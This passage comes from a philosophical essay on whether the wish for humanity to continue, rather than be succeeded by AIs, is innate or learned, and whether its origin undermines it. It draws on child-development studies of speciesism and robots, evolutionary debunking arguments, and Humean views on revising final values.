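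The wish for humanity to continue can vary in the same way. Someone who would give up a week of utopia just so that humans rather than aliens came next, with no further reason, would value humanity weakly but for its own sake. A novelist who would give up decades of life to be sure of having future readers might very strongly want humanity to survive, but only so that the novels would be read. The novelist would give up more to prevent extinction, but would also be more willing to accept AIs that enjoyed reading in place of humans.

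### Effective altruists and digital minds

In the study by Schubert and colleagues, people focused on existential risk were far more likely than the public to find extinction uniquely bad. This does not show that they were more attached to humans in particular, because none of the outcomes in the study involved something else replacing humanity.

The 2024 Effective Altruism Survey, a poll of people involved in the movement, asked whether most of the expected value in the future comes from the experiences of digital minds or other nonbiological beings. Overall, 22% agreed and about 47% disagreed. Among respondents who rated AI risk a top priority, 37% agreed and 30% disagreed. Among the most engaged respondents, 33% agreed and 34% disagreed.

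No comparable poll of the general public exists, but 72% of Americans opposed legal rights for AI, which suggests that the public would find the idea much stranger than effective altruists do. Effective altruists who agreed with the statement don't necessarily want AIs to replace us. They may just expect digital minds to far outnumber humans, and some may have been thinking of human minds copied onto computers.

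## Is favouring humans over AIs biologically built in?

Panickssery describes the preference for one's own kind as hardwired. The word could mean that nobody had to teach us to favour humans, that people everywhere do it, or that we could not stop if we tried. Evidence for one of these claims may have little bearing on the others.

### What "hardwired" could mean

Scientists more often say "innate", but that word is no clearer. The biologist Patrick Bateson found at least six meanings in use, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009). They include being present at birth, being an evolutionary adaptation and not being learned. Bateson and the philosopher Matteo Mameli later examined 26 proposed definitions and kept only eight. For the preference for humans over AIs, four claims matter most, and researchers could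 test each of them:

- The preference appears at birth or soon after.
- People in every culture have it.
- It develops without teaching.
- Experience does not easily change it.

A trait can pass some of these tests and fail others. Newly hatched ducklings need no teaching to follow the first suitable moving thing they see, but experience determines whether they follow a duck or a person. Beards aren't learned either, but they don't grow until puberty. People everywhere know that fire burns, but they all had to learn it. Someone may acquire a fear of dogs from a single bite and keep it for life.

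People easily slide from one meaning of "innate" to another. In a study by the philosopher Paul Griffiths and colleagues, people with no special training read about birds whose song differed in whether upbringing affected it, whether the whole species shared it, and whether it served a purpose. Evidence either that upbringing made no difference or that all the birds sang the song was enough for them to call it innate. In a later study, scientists answered in much the same way. In 1919 the psychologist Knight Dunlap complained about a writer who had assumed an instinct for fighting and concluded that there would always be wars. Someone who argues that we evolved to favour our own kind, and that people will therefore never accept AIs as equals, makes the same inference. *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation* describes the inference from "adaptation" to "innate" to "not learned"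 as highly unreliable.

### What could natural selection have produced?

It is easy to see how selection could make people care about their relatives. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that a gene for helping others tends to spread when

*rb* > *c*,

where *c* is what the helper loses, *b* is what the other individual gains (both counted in offspring), and *r* measures how closely the two are related. For full siblings *r* is 1/2, so a gene that costs its carrier one child can spread if a sibling gains more than two. For first cousins *r* is 1/8, so the cousin has to gain more than eight.

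*r* measures how much more likely than average two individuals are to share a gene, so it is zero for two randomly chosen members of a population. Selection for helping relatives therefore does not extend to helping humanity in general. A gene that made people work for the good of the whole species would benefit everyone equally, including people without the gene, but only its carriers would make the sacrifices.

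Selection could also have favoured loyalty to a group whose members helped each other. In *Becoming Speciesist*, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) suggest that putting one's own species first may have strengthened kinship, group cohesion and cooperation. That might explain why people would save a neighbour before a wolf. But group loyalty has also led people to fight neighbouring groups, so it doesn't reliably produce concern for all humans. Caviola and colleagues add that noticing intelligence in others probably helped our ancestors, since intelligent beings make useful allies and dangerous enemies. AIs could also be useful allies or dangerous enemies.

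A preference about the fate of the species is much harder to explain this way. Our distant ancestors never had to choose whether humanity would survive, and they didn't know how many other humans there were. Talking machines are too recent for us to have evolved any attitude to them in particular. If the survival preference has evolved roots, it is probably a by-product of feelings for family and group, which people extend to humanity once they know it exists. A by-product can still be powerful. Most people love ice cream because of a taste for sugar and fat that evolved long before ice cream existed. But if feelings for family can extend to eight billion strangers, they might also extend to AIs.

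### Hanson's "mind children"

Robin Hanson thinks evolution gives us a reason to welcome AIs. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, he accepts that we have deep instinctive fears of strange and powerful rivals, but argues that AIs are the wrong target because they are our descendants. Natural selection generally produces instincts to favour one's descendants, even very different ones. Hanson defines a person's "genes" as whatever parts of them code for their behaviour and that of their descendants. By this definition, most human "genes" have been in culture rather than DNA for at least ten thousand years. Developers are now giving AIs our tendencies towards friendship, laughter, law, inquiry and so on, so AIs will pass on our "genes". Hanson concludes that an instinct to fight AIs would be "a huge evolutionary mistake".

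Hanson compares people who fear AI to someone who wants to stop anyone leaving Earth, in case people in space one day become more powerful than those who stayed. The comparison holds only if AIs are descendants in the same sense as the children of space settlers, who would inherit their parents' DNA as well as their culture.

*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a blog post about Hanson's article, objects that he confuses two kinds of inheritance. DNA passes from parents to children, while ideas can pass between any two people. AIs will probably inherit our ideas but not our DNA, so their takeover would end our DNA's lineage. On this view, people who resist are not making an evolutionary mistake, because their DNA's lineage is competing with that of their ideas. The blogger thinks this competition has already caused birth rates to fall, because time and money spent on learning and spreading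 ideas cannot go towards raising children.

The objection seems right about the instincts we have, since most of them evolved through selection on DNA. But those instincts respond to cues, such as a baby's face, its crying, or years of living together, rather than to descent itself. Adoptive parents come to love unrelated children, and a reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick several times its own size. If people come to love AIs, it will probably be because AIs provide the right cues, whether or not they count as descendants.

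Even if Hanson were right about descent, his argument would only show which instincts selection favours. Selection would also favour a man who devoted his life to donating sperm, but few men feel they are making a mistake by doing something else. Whether the origin of a value should affect our confidence in it is a separate question.

### What do newborns prefer?

Within a few hours of birth, babies follow a simple moving face, with two spots for eyes and one for a mouth, more than they follow the same face scrambled or upside down, according to *Origins of Knowledge*. They also seem to notice how living things move. Researchers test this by filming an animal with points of light on its body and showing babies only the points. *Three Months-Old’ Preferences for Biological Motion Configuration and Its Subsequent Decline* reports that two-day-old babies preferred the lights of a walking chicken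 to lights that moved like a rigid object, but showed no preference between a walking figure and a scrambled version of it.

A baby can learn something in two days, and nobody can ethically raise one in the dark to rule that out. *When shapes are more than shapes* explains that researchers study chicks partly for this reason. Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005), in *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, hatched chicks in darkness and then showed them moving points of light. The chicks preferred to approach lights that moved like a living animal, even when the animal was a cat, a potential predator. Chicks that had never seen a face preferred human faces to scrambled images. According to *The Evolution of Social Orienting*, Japanese macaques with no earlier experience of faces looked at human faces for as long as monkey faces,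 and preferred both to objects.

These are some of the best candidates for innate social preferences, and none is a preference for the animal's own species. They direct a young animal's attention to faces and to things that move as if alive, and the animal then learns which ones matter to it. A robot with two eyes and a natural walk might attract a newborn's attention about as well as a person would. Even simple shapes that start moving by themselves attract chicks.

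A baby's gaze is also hard to interpret. Méary, Kitromilides and colleagues (2007) showed four-day-old babies two moving dots at once, and the babies looked longer at the one that did not move like a living thing. The researchers suggested that this dot's movement violated the babies' expectations. If a long look can mean either preference or surprise, we can infer little from it about what babies like, and even less about whom they would want to protect.

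### Would a child save the dog?

In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (2021), Wilks, Caviola, Kahane and Bloom asked 207 American children aged five to nine, and 222 adults, to imagine two sinking boats. They could save only one boat, or say that they couldn't decide. In some questions, one boat held one person and the other held one, two, ten or a hundred dogs. Other questions used pigs.

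When the choice was between one person and one dog, 35% of the children saved the person, 28% saved the dog, and the rest couldn't decide. Among adults, 85% saved the person and 8% saved the dog. Children were less likely to save a pig, with 57% saving the person and 18% the pig. When the choice was between one person and a hundred dogs, 71% of children saved the dogs, while 61% of adults still saved the person.

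Children and adults gave similar ratings for how intelligent people, dogs and pigs are and how much they can feel, so a higher opinion of dogs' minds probably doesn't explain why the children favoured humans less. The children also weren't just reporting whom they liked. In a second study, 61 children aged seven to nine predicted what "Mr. X", who always does the right thing, would do. They favoured humans slightly more than the children in the first study had, but still much less than adults did.

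Wilks and Caviola think that children may have a weak bias towards humans from early on, and that people may learn the much stronger adult bias from their society, probably in adolescence. In support of this, they found no clear change between ages five and nine. In the first study, children who regularly spent time with dogs valued dogs more than other children did. This suggests that experience matters, although families that love animals may be more likely to have a dog.

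A late change could also come from biological maturation, as beard growth does. The children's attitudes may also be learned. Children in American cities meet animals mainly as pets and as talking characters in books, and few of them know much about slaughterhouses. A farmer's child who has helped kill chickens might answer more like an adult. Studies of farm children would help show whether adults learn to put humans first or city children learn to value animals unusually highly.

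McGuire, Palmer and Faber (2022), in *The Development of Speciesism*, surveyed 479 people in England: children aged nine to twelve, students aged 18 to 21, and adults aged 29 to 59. When sorting pictures, the children were about equally likely to call a farm animal "food" or "pet", while 80% of the older adults who chose one of the two said "food". The children thought people should treat pigs as well as they treat other humans. The students had harsher views than the older adults on how pigs should be treated, so attitudes did not become steadily harsher with age. The pandemic prevented McGuire and colleagues from surveying teenagers, so we do not know how attitudes develop in the years when they seem to change.

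### What if the animal is as clever as a person?

These studies leave open whether adults favour humans for being human or for being clever. Caviola and colleagues separated the two with a story about magical snow that made some people and monkeys very clever and others much less so. All could feel pain and emotion equally. American and Spanish participants, including children aged six to ten, then chose whom to save from a sinking boat.

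The table gives the average choices. A score of −1 would mean that everyone saved the person, and +1 that everyone saved the monkey.

| Choice | US adults | US children | Spanish adults | Spanish children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clever person or less clever monkey | −0.77 | 0.12 | −0.71 | −0.27 |
| Clever person or equally clever monkey | −0.62 | −0.14 | −0.60 | −0.18 |
| Less clever person or clever monkey | −0.16 | 0.05 | −0.16 | 0.19 |
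| Clever person or monkey cleverer than any human | −0.20 | 0.41 | −0.09 | 0.45 |

The second row is the best test of favouring humans as such, because the person and the monkey differ only in species. Adults clearly favoured the person, while children showed a much weaker preference. Caviola and colleagues conclude that speciesism grows stronger as children become adults.

The last row may matter more for AI. When the monkey was cleverer than any human, adults' preference for the person almost disappeared in Spain and became weak in the United States. So adults do favour their own species, but a big enough difference in intelligence can largely cancel this out, which would be surprising if the preference were fixed. However, this is only one imaginary choice, and the monkey in the sinking boat poses no threat to anyone.

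The difference between children and adults was also less clear when the choice was between saving one person and saving five monkeys. Children were slightly more willing than adults to save the monkeys in all four versions of this choice, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

### When do people stop worrying about robots?

In *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom (2025) asked similar questions about machines. In their first experiment, 116 children aged four to thirteen heard about a boy who pushed Drew to the ground and called him a mean name. Depending on the group, Drew was another boy, a humanoid robot or a toy bear. The children rated, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (a lot), how much this hurt Drew and how much Drew could feel things like fear and hunger. In the second experiment, 156 adults answered the same questions.

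| | Boy | Robot | Toy bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much it hurt, children | 2.78 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| How much it hurt, adults | 2.27 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Capacity to feel, children | 2.50 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Capacity to feel, adults | 2.63 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

The children thought pushing a robot deserved about as much punishment as pushing a boy. Adults thought it deserved less, and rated the robot as no more able to feel than the bear.

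In a third experiment, with 148 children aged five to ten, older children saw less capacity for feeling in robots than younger children did, and found it more acceptable to hurt a robot. Children's beliefs about whether Drew could feel predicted their judgments about harm better than their beliefs about whether Drew had self-control or knew right from wrong.

Some of the younger children may have been pretending. To make caring require a sacrifice, Reinecke and colleagues gave another 151 children four tokens each, which they could exchange for a prize or give away. On average, the children did not give significantly less to the robot than to the boy, though older children favoured the boy more. But some children also gave tokens to a rock, which suggests that they were playing along or trying to look generous in front of the experimenter.

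Children seem to care about how things are treated even when those things don't look human. In a Duke University study reported by Neuroscience News, children aged four to eleven thought that the smart speaker Alexa had more humanlike thoughts and emotions than a Roomba vacuum, but they felt that nobody should yell at or harm either one. Older children felt this less strongly.

### Why are adults polite to computers?

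Adults may treat machines socially even while denying that they have feelings. In the 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues began a line of research called "Computers As Social Actors". In one experiment, people rated a computer they had used more favourably when that computer asked for their opinion than when a different one did, as if they were sparing its feelings. In *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, Pauketat and Anthis (2022) summarise this research as showing that people apply similar social rules to machines and humans. Some people even become attached to chatbots.

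A machine that takes turns in conversation triggers our social responses, whatever its user believes about it. This would be odd if evolution had given us a specific aversion to artificial minds. It makes more sense if those responses evolved when only people could hold a conversation.

But people can treat something as a companion without treating it as an equal. In an earlier experiment that Reinecke and colleagues cite, 90 children aged nine, twelve and fifteen played with a humanoid robot until an adult interrupted its turn in a game and put it in a closet, ignoring its objections. Most said that the robot had feelings, could be their friend and deserved fair treatment, but they also thought it was all right to buy and sell it. The fifteen-year-olds were the least likely to think the robot had a mind and moral standing.

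### Do attitudes differ between cultures?

Caviola and colleagues found similar results in the United States and Spain, even though bullfighting and ham are part of Spanish culture. Paruzel-Czachura (2024) found that children in Poland were also less inclined than adults to put humans first. These are all Western countries, so children elsewhere may answer differently.

Putting humans before animals is very widespread among adults. Wilks and Caviola cite a large international study of dilemmas involving self-driving cars, in which saving humans rather than animals was one of the two strongest preferences worldwide. But almost every society uses animals for food or work, so people everywhere may learn to put humans first. Attitudes to particular animals do vary, since some cultures eat dogs and others hold cows sacred. Coleman and colleagues found that American and Chinese adults agree about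 human extinction, but this doesn't show that the judgment is unlearned either.

There is less evidence about machines. Some scholars think that in Japan, Shinto beliefs and the building of humanlike robots have together encouraged "techno-animism", the belief that technology can have a soul or life force. Pauketat and Anthis measured this belief in 300 American adults and found that it was among the strongest predictors of moral concern for AIs, along with being a science fiction fan, feeling positive emotions towards AIs, and having little prejudice against them for being made of silicon.

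People who already sympathise with robots may choose to read science fiction, so the survey's findings about science fiction fans can't establish that culture shapes attitudes towards AIs. The link with prejudice is unsurprising, since not being prejudiced against AIs is close to being morally concerned about them. Asking people in Japan and the United States the same questions would be more informative.

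### What looks innate, and what looks learned?

An interest in faces and living movement is the tendency most likely to be innate. It appears within days of birth, and chicks show it without any visual experience. Children tend to favour their own group by preschool age, according to research that Wilks and Caviola cite, but they have to learn which groups they belong to. They may also have a weak bias towards humans, since most children in the first boat study chose to save the person rather than the pig.

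Adults' strong tendency to rank humans above animals seems at least partly learned, though this is uncertain because evidence about teenagers and non-Western children is missing. People must also learn the idea of humanity as a single thing that could end before they can care about its future. A learned attachment can still be hard to lose, as a native accent can.

The results about animals only partly apply to AIs. Children and adults agreed about how much dogs and pigs can feel but disagreed about how much these animals matter. With robots, they disagreed about how much the robots can feel. Adults may care little about robots mainly because they think robots can't feel. If so, good evidence that an AI was conscious could change their minds. But adults already believe that pigs can suffer, and most of them still eat pork. People who became convinced that AIs were conscious might start treating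 them as fellow beings, or might still give their suffering little weight, as they do with pigs.

AIs could also seem threatening in a way that pigs do not. Pauketat and Anthis cite research in which people felt that robots threatened their resources and safety when the robots outperformed humans. So greater intelligence, which made people more likely to rescue the imaginary monkey, might make people less willing to help an AI.

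All of these experiments are about how to treat individuals, which may be a separate question from whether humanity should continue. A child who would save a dog before a stranger might still be horrified by a world with dogs and no people, and an adult who would always save the stranger might not mind if humanity came to a peaceful end in a thousand years. Developmental psychologists have not yet asked children whether they want there always to be people, or whether kind robots could take people's place.

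## Does the preference's origin count against it?

If natural selection and upbringing explain why people are attached to humanity, people might feel the attachment whether or not humanity deserves it. A debunking argument uses this kind of explanation to conclude that the belief it explains is unjustified. François Jaquet illustrates the idea in *A Debunking Argument Against Speciesism* (2019) with a pill that makes people believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo. If you found out that you believed this only because of the pill, you should stop being sure of it until you had checked a history book, even though the belief is true.

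### The argument in steps

Debunking arguments share a simple structure, which Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out: some process explains a belief, the process has no connection with the truth, and so the belief is unjustified. Applied to humanity's survival, the argument runs as follows:

1. People believe that humanity is worth preserving for its own sake because it seems so to them, and it seems so because evolution and culture attached them to their own kind.
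2. Evolution and culture would have attached them to their own kind whether or not it was worth preserving.
3. So the fact that humanity seems worth preserving is no evidence that it is.
4. So people who have no other evidence are not justified in believing it.

The argument challenges the belief that humanity is worth preserving. Someone could accept all four steps and still want humanity to survive, because a wish cannot be true or false. The argument also doesn't show that humanity is not worth preserving. If a human future and an AI future were equally good in every other way, a successful debunking would leave us with no reason to prefer either. The debunking would matter more in a case like Shiller's, where the AIs would live much better lives and humanity's special value would be the only reason to prefer the human future.

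The first step requires more than an explanation of what caused the preference. Kahane notes that if Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics, but this casts no doubt on relativity, because Einstein had good reasons for believing it. Some people also have reasons for thinking that humanity is worth preserving. Frick, for example, compares it with languages and works of art, which nobody evolved to protect. A debunker could reply that people accept Frick's argument only because they already wanted its conclusion. That may be true of some of them, but the debunker would need evidence. The debunking argument is stronger against people who value humanity simply as their own kind and have no further reason to give.

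Whether the attachment is innate or learned makes little difference here. Kahane thinks the problem is worse if it is an accidental by-product of evolution, because the process is then even more like tossing a coin. Customs can also mislead people. Singer suggests that many people's views on abortion and euthanasia come from growing up in societies that Christianity had dominated for two thousand years.

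### Jaquet on tribalism

Jaquet, in *Speciesism and Tribalism* (2021), applies this kind of argument to the belief that human interests matter more than the similar interests of animals. He traces the belief largely to tribalism, the tendency to favour members of one's own group. People divide individuals into "us" and "them" and come to believe that "we" deserve better treatment. Almost any boundary between groups can have this effect. In one experiment, researchers openly divided people at random, and participants still preferred giving their own group less money to letting the other group have more. In another, British participants matched words such as "wild" and "pet" with French names more often than with English ones.

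Jaquet gives two reasons to distrust beliefs that come from tribalism. Tribalism evolved because it helped people live in tribes of a few thousand, which has nothing to do with whose interests matter. It also has a bad record, since it has led people to believe that other races matter less. The second reason should worry even someone who thinks evolution is a good guide to morality.

Tribalism could affect attitudes to AIs in the same way. Jaquet suspects that debates about speciesism strengthen it by constantly dividing the world into humans and everything else. Asking people to choose between a human future and an AI future also divides humans from others, so some of their resistance to the AI future may come from how the question is framed.

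But tribalism may not be the only source of the wish for humanity to continue. According to Jaquet, our sense of special duties to family and friends comes from different evolved tendencies, though he thinks those duties may also be open to debunking. If people love humanity as a sort of extended family, the history of racism is weaker evidence against their wish for it to continue. Tribalism seems to explain the wish that humans rather than AIs should run the world better than it explains sadness at the thought that no more children will be born.

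In his 2019 paper, Jaquet blames a different process. Most people who eat meat also think it is wrong to harm animals unnecessarily, and they can ease the discomfort by deciding that animals matter less. In three online studies with Florian Cova, meat-eaters agreed more strongly with speciesist statements after reading about the harm meat does to animals than after reading something neutral on that point, such as the health benefits of a vegetarian diet. This process can hardly explain why anyone wants humanity to last another million years, but it could become relevant to AIs if people who depended on their labour began to suspect that AIs could suffer.

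Jaquet proposes subtracting whatever confidence comes from unreliable processes. If someone were 80% confident that humans matter more, and tribalism and the discomfort about meat had each contributed 20 percentage points, only 40% confidence would be justified. Jaquet thinks the real figure is probably below 50%, but nobody has measured these contributions, and their combined effect may not equal their sum.

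### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Jaquet tries to discredit one moral belief without discrediting others. Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, raises a much wider problem. She argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad independently of anyone's attitudes, including the attitudes people would have after careful reflection.

Street argues that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. For example, we think we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that we should repay kindness. Creatures with the opposite values would have left few descendants. If we had evolved more like social insects, we might care overwhelmingly about our community and value our own survival only when it was useful to the group. Street thinks people inherit simpler tendencies, such as feeling drawn to protect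 their young, rather than finished moral judgments. Culture and reflection then built on those tendencies.

Realists have to say whether selection pushed us towards the truth about value. If it did not, Street argues, we could reach that truth only by luck, like someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. Thinking harder would not correct our values, because we can test them only against other values, and selection shaped those too.

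Realists could instead say that our ancestors survived because they were good at recognising what is valuable, but Street considers this poor science. Noticing a fire helps an animal survive because fire burns. But parents who cared for their children left more descendants because of that care, and saying that the children really were valuable adds nothing to the explanation. Street says the same about the belief that killing humans is worse than killing animals. The realist account also doesn't explain our tendency to treat outsiders worse, which many people now regard as a mistake.

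Not all realists are convinced by Street's dilemma. In *Darwin and moral realism*, Skarsaune (2011) argues that realists can accept one side of it if a particular normative claim is true and the other side if that claim is false, so the dilemma raises no new problem for them. Street herself responds to the dilemma by giving up realism and keeping our values.

### Does the argument prove too much?

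People who debunk the love of humanity usually want to replace it with something else, such as equal concern for the happiness of humans and AIs. But evolution can explain concern for happiness at least as easily. Animals that enjoyed being injured would have been less likely to survive, so we would think pain was bad whether or not it was. If an evolutionary origin is enough to discredit a value, we have no more reason to want a galaxy of happy AIs than an empty one.

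Kahane shows how easily such arguments can be reversed. The psychologist Joshua Greene asks whether we can comfortably ignore faraway children just because evolution did not make us feel for them. Kahane answers that an egoist could equally ask why we should make sacrifices for anybody just because evolution *did* make us feel for them. Likewise, if someone objects that we favour humans over AIs only because of our evolutionary past, we can reply that this is also why we care about anyone at all.

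Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer try to exempt impartial concern, arguing that reason, not evolution, leads us to the principle that everyone's good counts equally. Singer points out that natural selection would hardly have favoured people who helped strangers as readily as their own children. Kahane replies by imagining a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his garden. Someone tells him there is nothing special about his garden, so he should count all the grass in the world. But if counting grass is pointless, counting more of it is no improvement. Similarly, if our concern for relatives has a suspect origin, reasoning that extends the concern to everyone may be suspect too.

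Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and impartiality*, adds that the principle of equal concern depends on a view about what deserves concern. If evolution discredits partiality, it also discredits our conviction that suffering is bad. If we can defend that conviction despite its origin, the evolutionary argument against partiality fails. Impartiality may also have an embarrassing cultural history. Kahane points out that Nietzsche would have seen Singer's utilitarianism as a leftover of Judeo-Christian morality.

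Jaquet defends his more limited argument by saying that we have much better evidence that tribalism evolved than that our moral sense as a whole did. Perhaps we recognise moral truths with the same general intelligence we use for arithmetic. The philosopher Michael Huemer compares this to seeing stars. Our ancestors needed eyes only for things on Earth, but those eyes could see the stars too. This might explain how we know that we should treat like cases alike. It is less convincing as an explanation of how we know that pain is bad, because evolution would have led us to believe that without any reasoning. Frick could use the same defence and say that intelligence lets us recognise humanity's value.

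Mogensen and MacAskill (2022), in *Evolution, utilitarianism, and normative uncertainty*, concede that our beliefs about well-being seem especially open to debunking. They argue that utilitarianism can still matter in practice if rational people take account of their uncertainty about which moral views are right. For example, someone who thought it only slightly likely that suffering matters might still try to prevent a great deal of it, because if nothing matters, they have no reason not to. But by the same reasoning, a slight chance that humanity has final value would also count for something.

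The objection does not make all values equally suspect. Kahane allows that if evolution influenced some of our values more than others, we could lower our confidence in each accordingly, though he thinks the doubt would extend to far more of them than most debunkers expect. The objection also does not affect Jaquet's point about tribalism's bad record, which does not rely on evolution. Group loyalty has often led people to conclusions they later regretted, and it is hard to think of a similar record for the belief that agony is bad.

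### Realists and anti-realists

Evolution could have led us away from the truth about value only if there is such a truth. Kahane therefore thinks that debunking arguments work only against people who believe in objective values. For anti-realists, things are valuable ultimately because of what people care about. Everyone's final values are then contingent, including the love of humanity, the love of one's children and equal concern for all, so contingency alone cannot be a defect in any of them. Kahane notes that Bernard Williams had no reason to be troubled by debunking arguments. The same is true of anyone who agrees with *Alignment and succession* that people's goals need no proof.

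An odd consequence is that someone who loved humanity but had no argument for its value might have to stop believing it was worth preserving if they became a realist. They could believe it again if they later gave up realism. Neither change would require learning anything new about humans or AIs.

Under anti-realism, people can still be wrong about what is valuable. On one version of the view that Street describes, a person's reasons depend on which of their value judgments would survive if they tested them all against each other. Someone who thinks outsiders matter less is mistaken if that judgment would not survive the test. The origin of a value can therefore matter indirectly. A person who hates tribalism, and discovers that their preference for humans is an instance of it, may be unable to keep both attitudes. Another person may find that the preference fits well with their love of their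 family and home town. On this view, neither has overlooked a fact about humanity's value. Realists will find this unsatisfying, because they think the end of humanity either would or would not be a great loss, whatever anyone concludes about it.

Street argues that even pain, which seems bad whatever anyone thinks, is bad for those who have it at least partly because they mind it. Her example is a hospital patient with a broken leg who takes a drug that makes the sensation enjoyable. The leg still needs to heal, but it is hard to believe that the sensation itself is still bad. By the same reasoning, pain would be bad for a conscious AI that minded it. For an anti-realist, whether that gave humans a reason to help would depend on what humans care about, so neither concern for AIs nor love of humanity would be the more objective value.

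### Which of your origins are you?

In *Which Of Your Origins Are You?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson asks which of the influences that made us we should embrace and which we should treat as errors. Most people, he says, get their values mainly from their culture, mixed with personality, experience and perhaps some thought. These values work well enough in ordinary life but are vague about very different worlds. If they had to choose between strange futures, most people would react to superficial details.

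Hanson describes two extremes. We could accept every accident that shaped our choices, including how someone happened to word a question. Or we could see ourselves as products of natural selection on both genes and culture, with the central aim of continuing to win that competition, and reject anything in ourselves that didn't help our descendants in the long run. Hanson finds the first extreme hard to accept and sees no principled place to stop in between, so he is tempted by the second.

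A man might prefer a human future partly because his grandmother taught him to care about the generations to come, and partly because somebody described the AIs to him as cold and metallic. If he accepted every accidental influence on his values, he would keep the preference. If he cared only about winning at natural selection, he would ask whether the preference helped his descendants. Hanson counts AIs that inherit our culture as descendants, and in Overcoming Bias' *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* he counts even a novelist's novels, so by that standard the man's preference for humans could be a mistake. Counting only DNA would not justify the preference either, because selection would then favour his own family line rather than humanity as a whole.

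One reader tested Hanson's second extreme with another choice. Your descendants could either become mouse-like rodents that spread across the galaxy aboard the ships of aliens who are fond of them, or remain intelligent but few and never leave Earth. The rodents would be more successful in evolutionary terms, but most people would presumably choose the intelligent descendants, because they care about what their descendants are like as well as how many there are.

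Another reader asked why we shouldn't simply apply our values to strange futures, even though those values are accidents of our biology, time and place. The reader thought that, without objective moral facts, there was nothing to discover here, only a choice to make, like deciding whether to eat a piece of cake. This is a good reply to the demand for a principle, but it does not address the vagueness of our values. The man cannot apply his values to a future if they are too vague to judge it by.

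The test Street describes falls between Hanson's extremes. Now that the man knows about each influence, he could ask whether he would stand by its effect on him, given everything else he cares about. He would probably disown his reaction to the metal and might well keep what his grandmother taught him. He might also discover that he cares a great deal about the next few generations and has no settled view about who should be alive in a million years.

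## Can there be reasons to give up a final value?

Suppose Nora has always wanted humanity to last for its own sake. She would choose a human future over an equally happy AI future, and when friends ask why, she has no further reason to give. In her sixties she starts using an AI to help translate her grandfather's letters. She talks with it most days for ten years and comes to love it. She then notices that the thought of AIs inheriting the Earth no longer upsets her.

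Final values can change, as people who fall out of love know. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can have a *reason* to change one, or whether such changes just happen to people. The answer may depend on which of these things happened to Nora:

- She found out that she was wrong about a fact, such as whether AIs can love.
- She worked out more exactly what she had meant by "humanity".
- She found that her wish conflicted with something else she cared about.
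- She got to know a kind of value she had never come across before.
- Her feelings drifted, for no reason at all.

### What Hume's view allows

The philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will* that reasoning cannot tell anyone what to want for its own sake. Reasoning finds out what is true, including what causes what. A merchant adds up his accounts to learn what he needs to pay his debts, but the total would not move him if he didn't care about paying them. Wants are neither true nor false, any more than thirst is, so reason cannot contradict them. Hume wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He even said that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger.

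For Hume, a want can be unreasonable only when it comes with a false belief, either about what exists or about how to get something. Even then, he blames the belief, not the want. For example, I may long for a fruit because I think it is delicious, and stop as soon as you convince me that it isn't.

Final values can rest on false beliefs too. Someone who treasures a dress for its own sake because it was Princess Diana's may lose interest on learning that it was somebody else's. Nora may have treasured humanity because she believed only humans could love anyone. If she learned that AIs can love, she would lose that reason for setting humans apart, and Hume could agree that she had corrected a mistake. But she would need good evidence, and ten years of affectionate conversation is weak evidence, because an AI trained on human writing might produce affectionate words whether or not it felt anything.

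In *Instrumentalism*, Fehige (2001) defends a modern version of this view. Roughly, something is dear to you if, when sober, awake and undistracted, you would be happier fully picturing it than fully picturing its absence. Nora could therefore also be wrong about what is dear to her. Perhaps she had only ever pictured an AI future as rows of metal boxes, and had never found out how she would feel about one full of friends. But on this view she could not be wrong to hold something dear.

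Hume thought that some desires, such as kindness to children and the love of life, are so calm that we mistake them for conclusions of reason. On his view, the many people who feel that reason tells them humanity should continue are making this mistake. Nora could be making the same mistake about her new conviction that AIs deserve a place in the future.

One objection is that Hume's followers already accept a norm of reason that does not depend on what people want. According to *Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter, 2024), the norm that we should take the necessary means to our ends is objective, since someone who breaks it is open to criticism whether or not they want to follow it. If one such norm can exist, we need an argument for why there can't be others about which ends to have. A thorough sceptic could avoid the problem by rejecting the norm about means as well, and Hume himself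 may have done so.

### Working out what "humanity" meant

We cannot reason about means until the end is fairly clear. Someone who wants to give a colleague a good send-off has to decide what would make it good before booking anything. Aurel Kolnai, in his essay "Deliberation Is of Ends", and David Wiggins both thought that practical reasoning includes clarifying ends in this way.

Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, finds in Aristotle a distinction between means to an end and constituents of it. A drug is a means of relieving pain because it causes the relief. A constituent is part of the end, so having it counts as at least partly achieving the end. Speeches, for example, are more a part of a good send-off than a cause of one. As Wiggins reads Aristotle, working out what an end consists in is partly an intellectual problem, so people can do it well or badly.

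For most of her life, Nora didn't need to decide whether "humanity" meant the species, its culture, or any beings with minds like ours, because she expected them all to survive or die out together. Now she might conclude that she had always valued beings who tease each other, keep promises and mourn their dead, and that her wish therefore already included any AIs that do these things.

She could also have picked that meaning because it suits her. Richardson (1994) argues in *Specifying ends* that ends need not be absolute, so "I want humanity to last" need not apply to every conceivable case. *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), a Harvard dissertation, proposes that a person choose the interpretation of each end that makes all of their ends fit together best. If Nora has spent her life insisting that ancestry doesn't matter, a wish that depends entirely on ancestry fits badly with her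 other ends.

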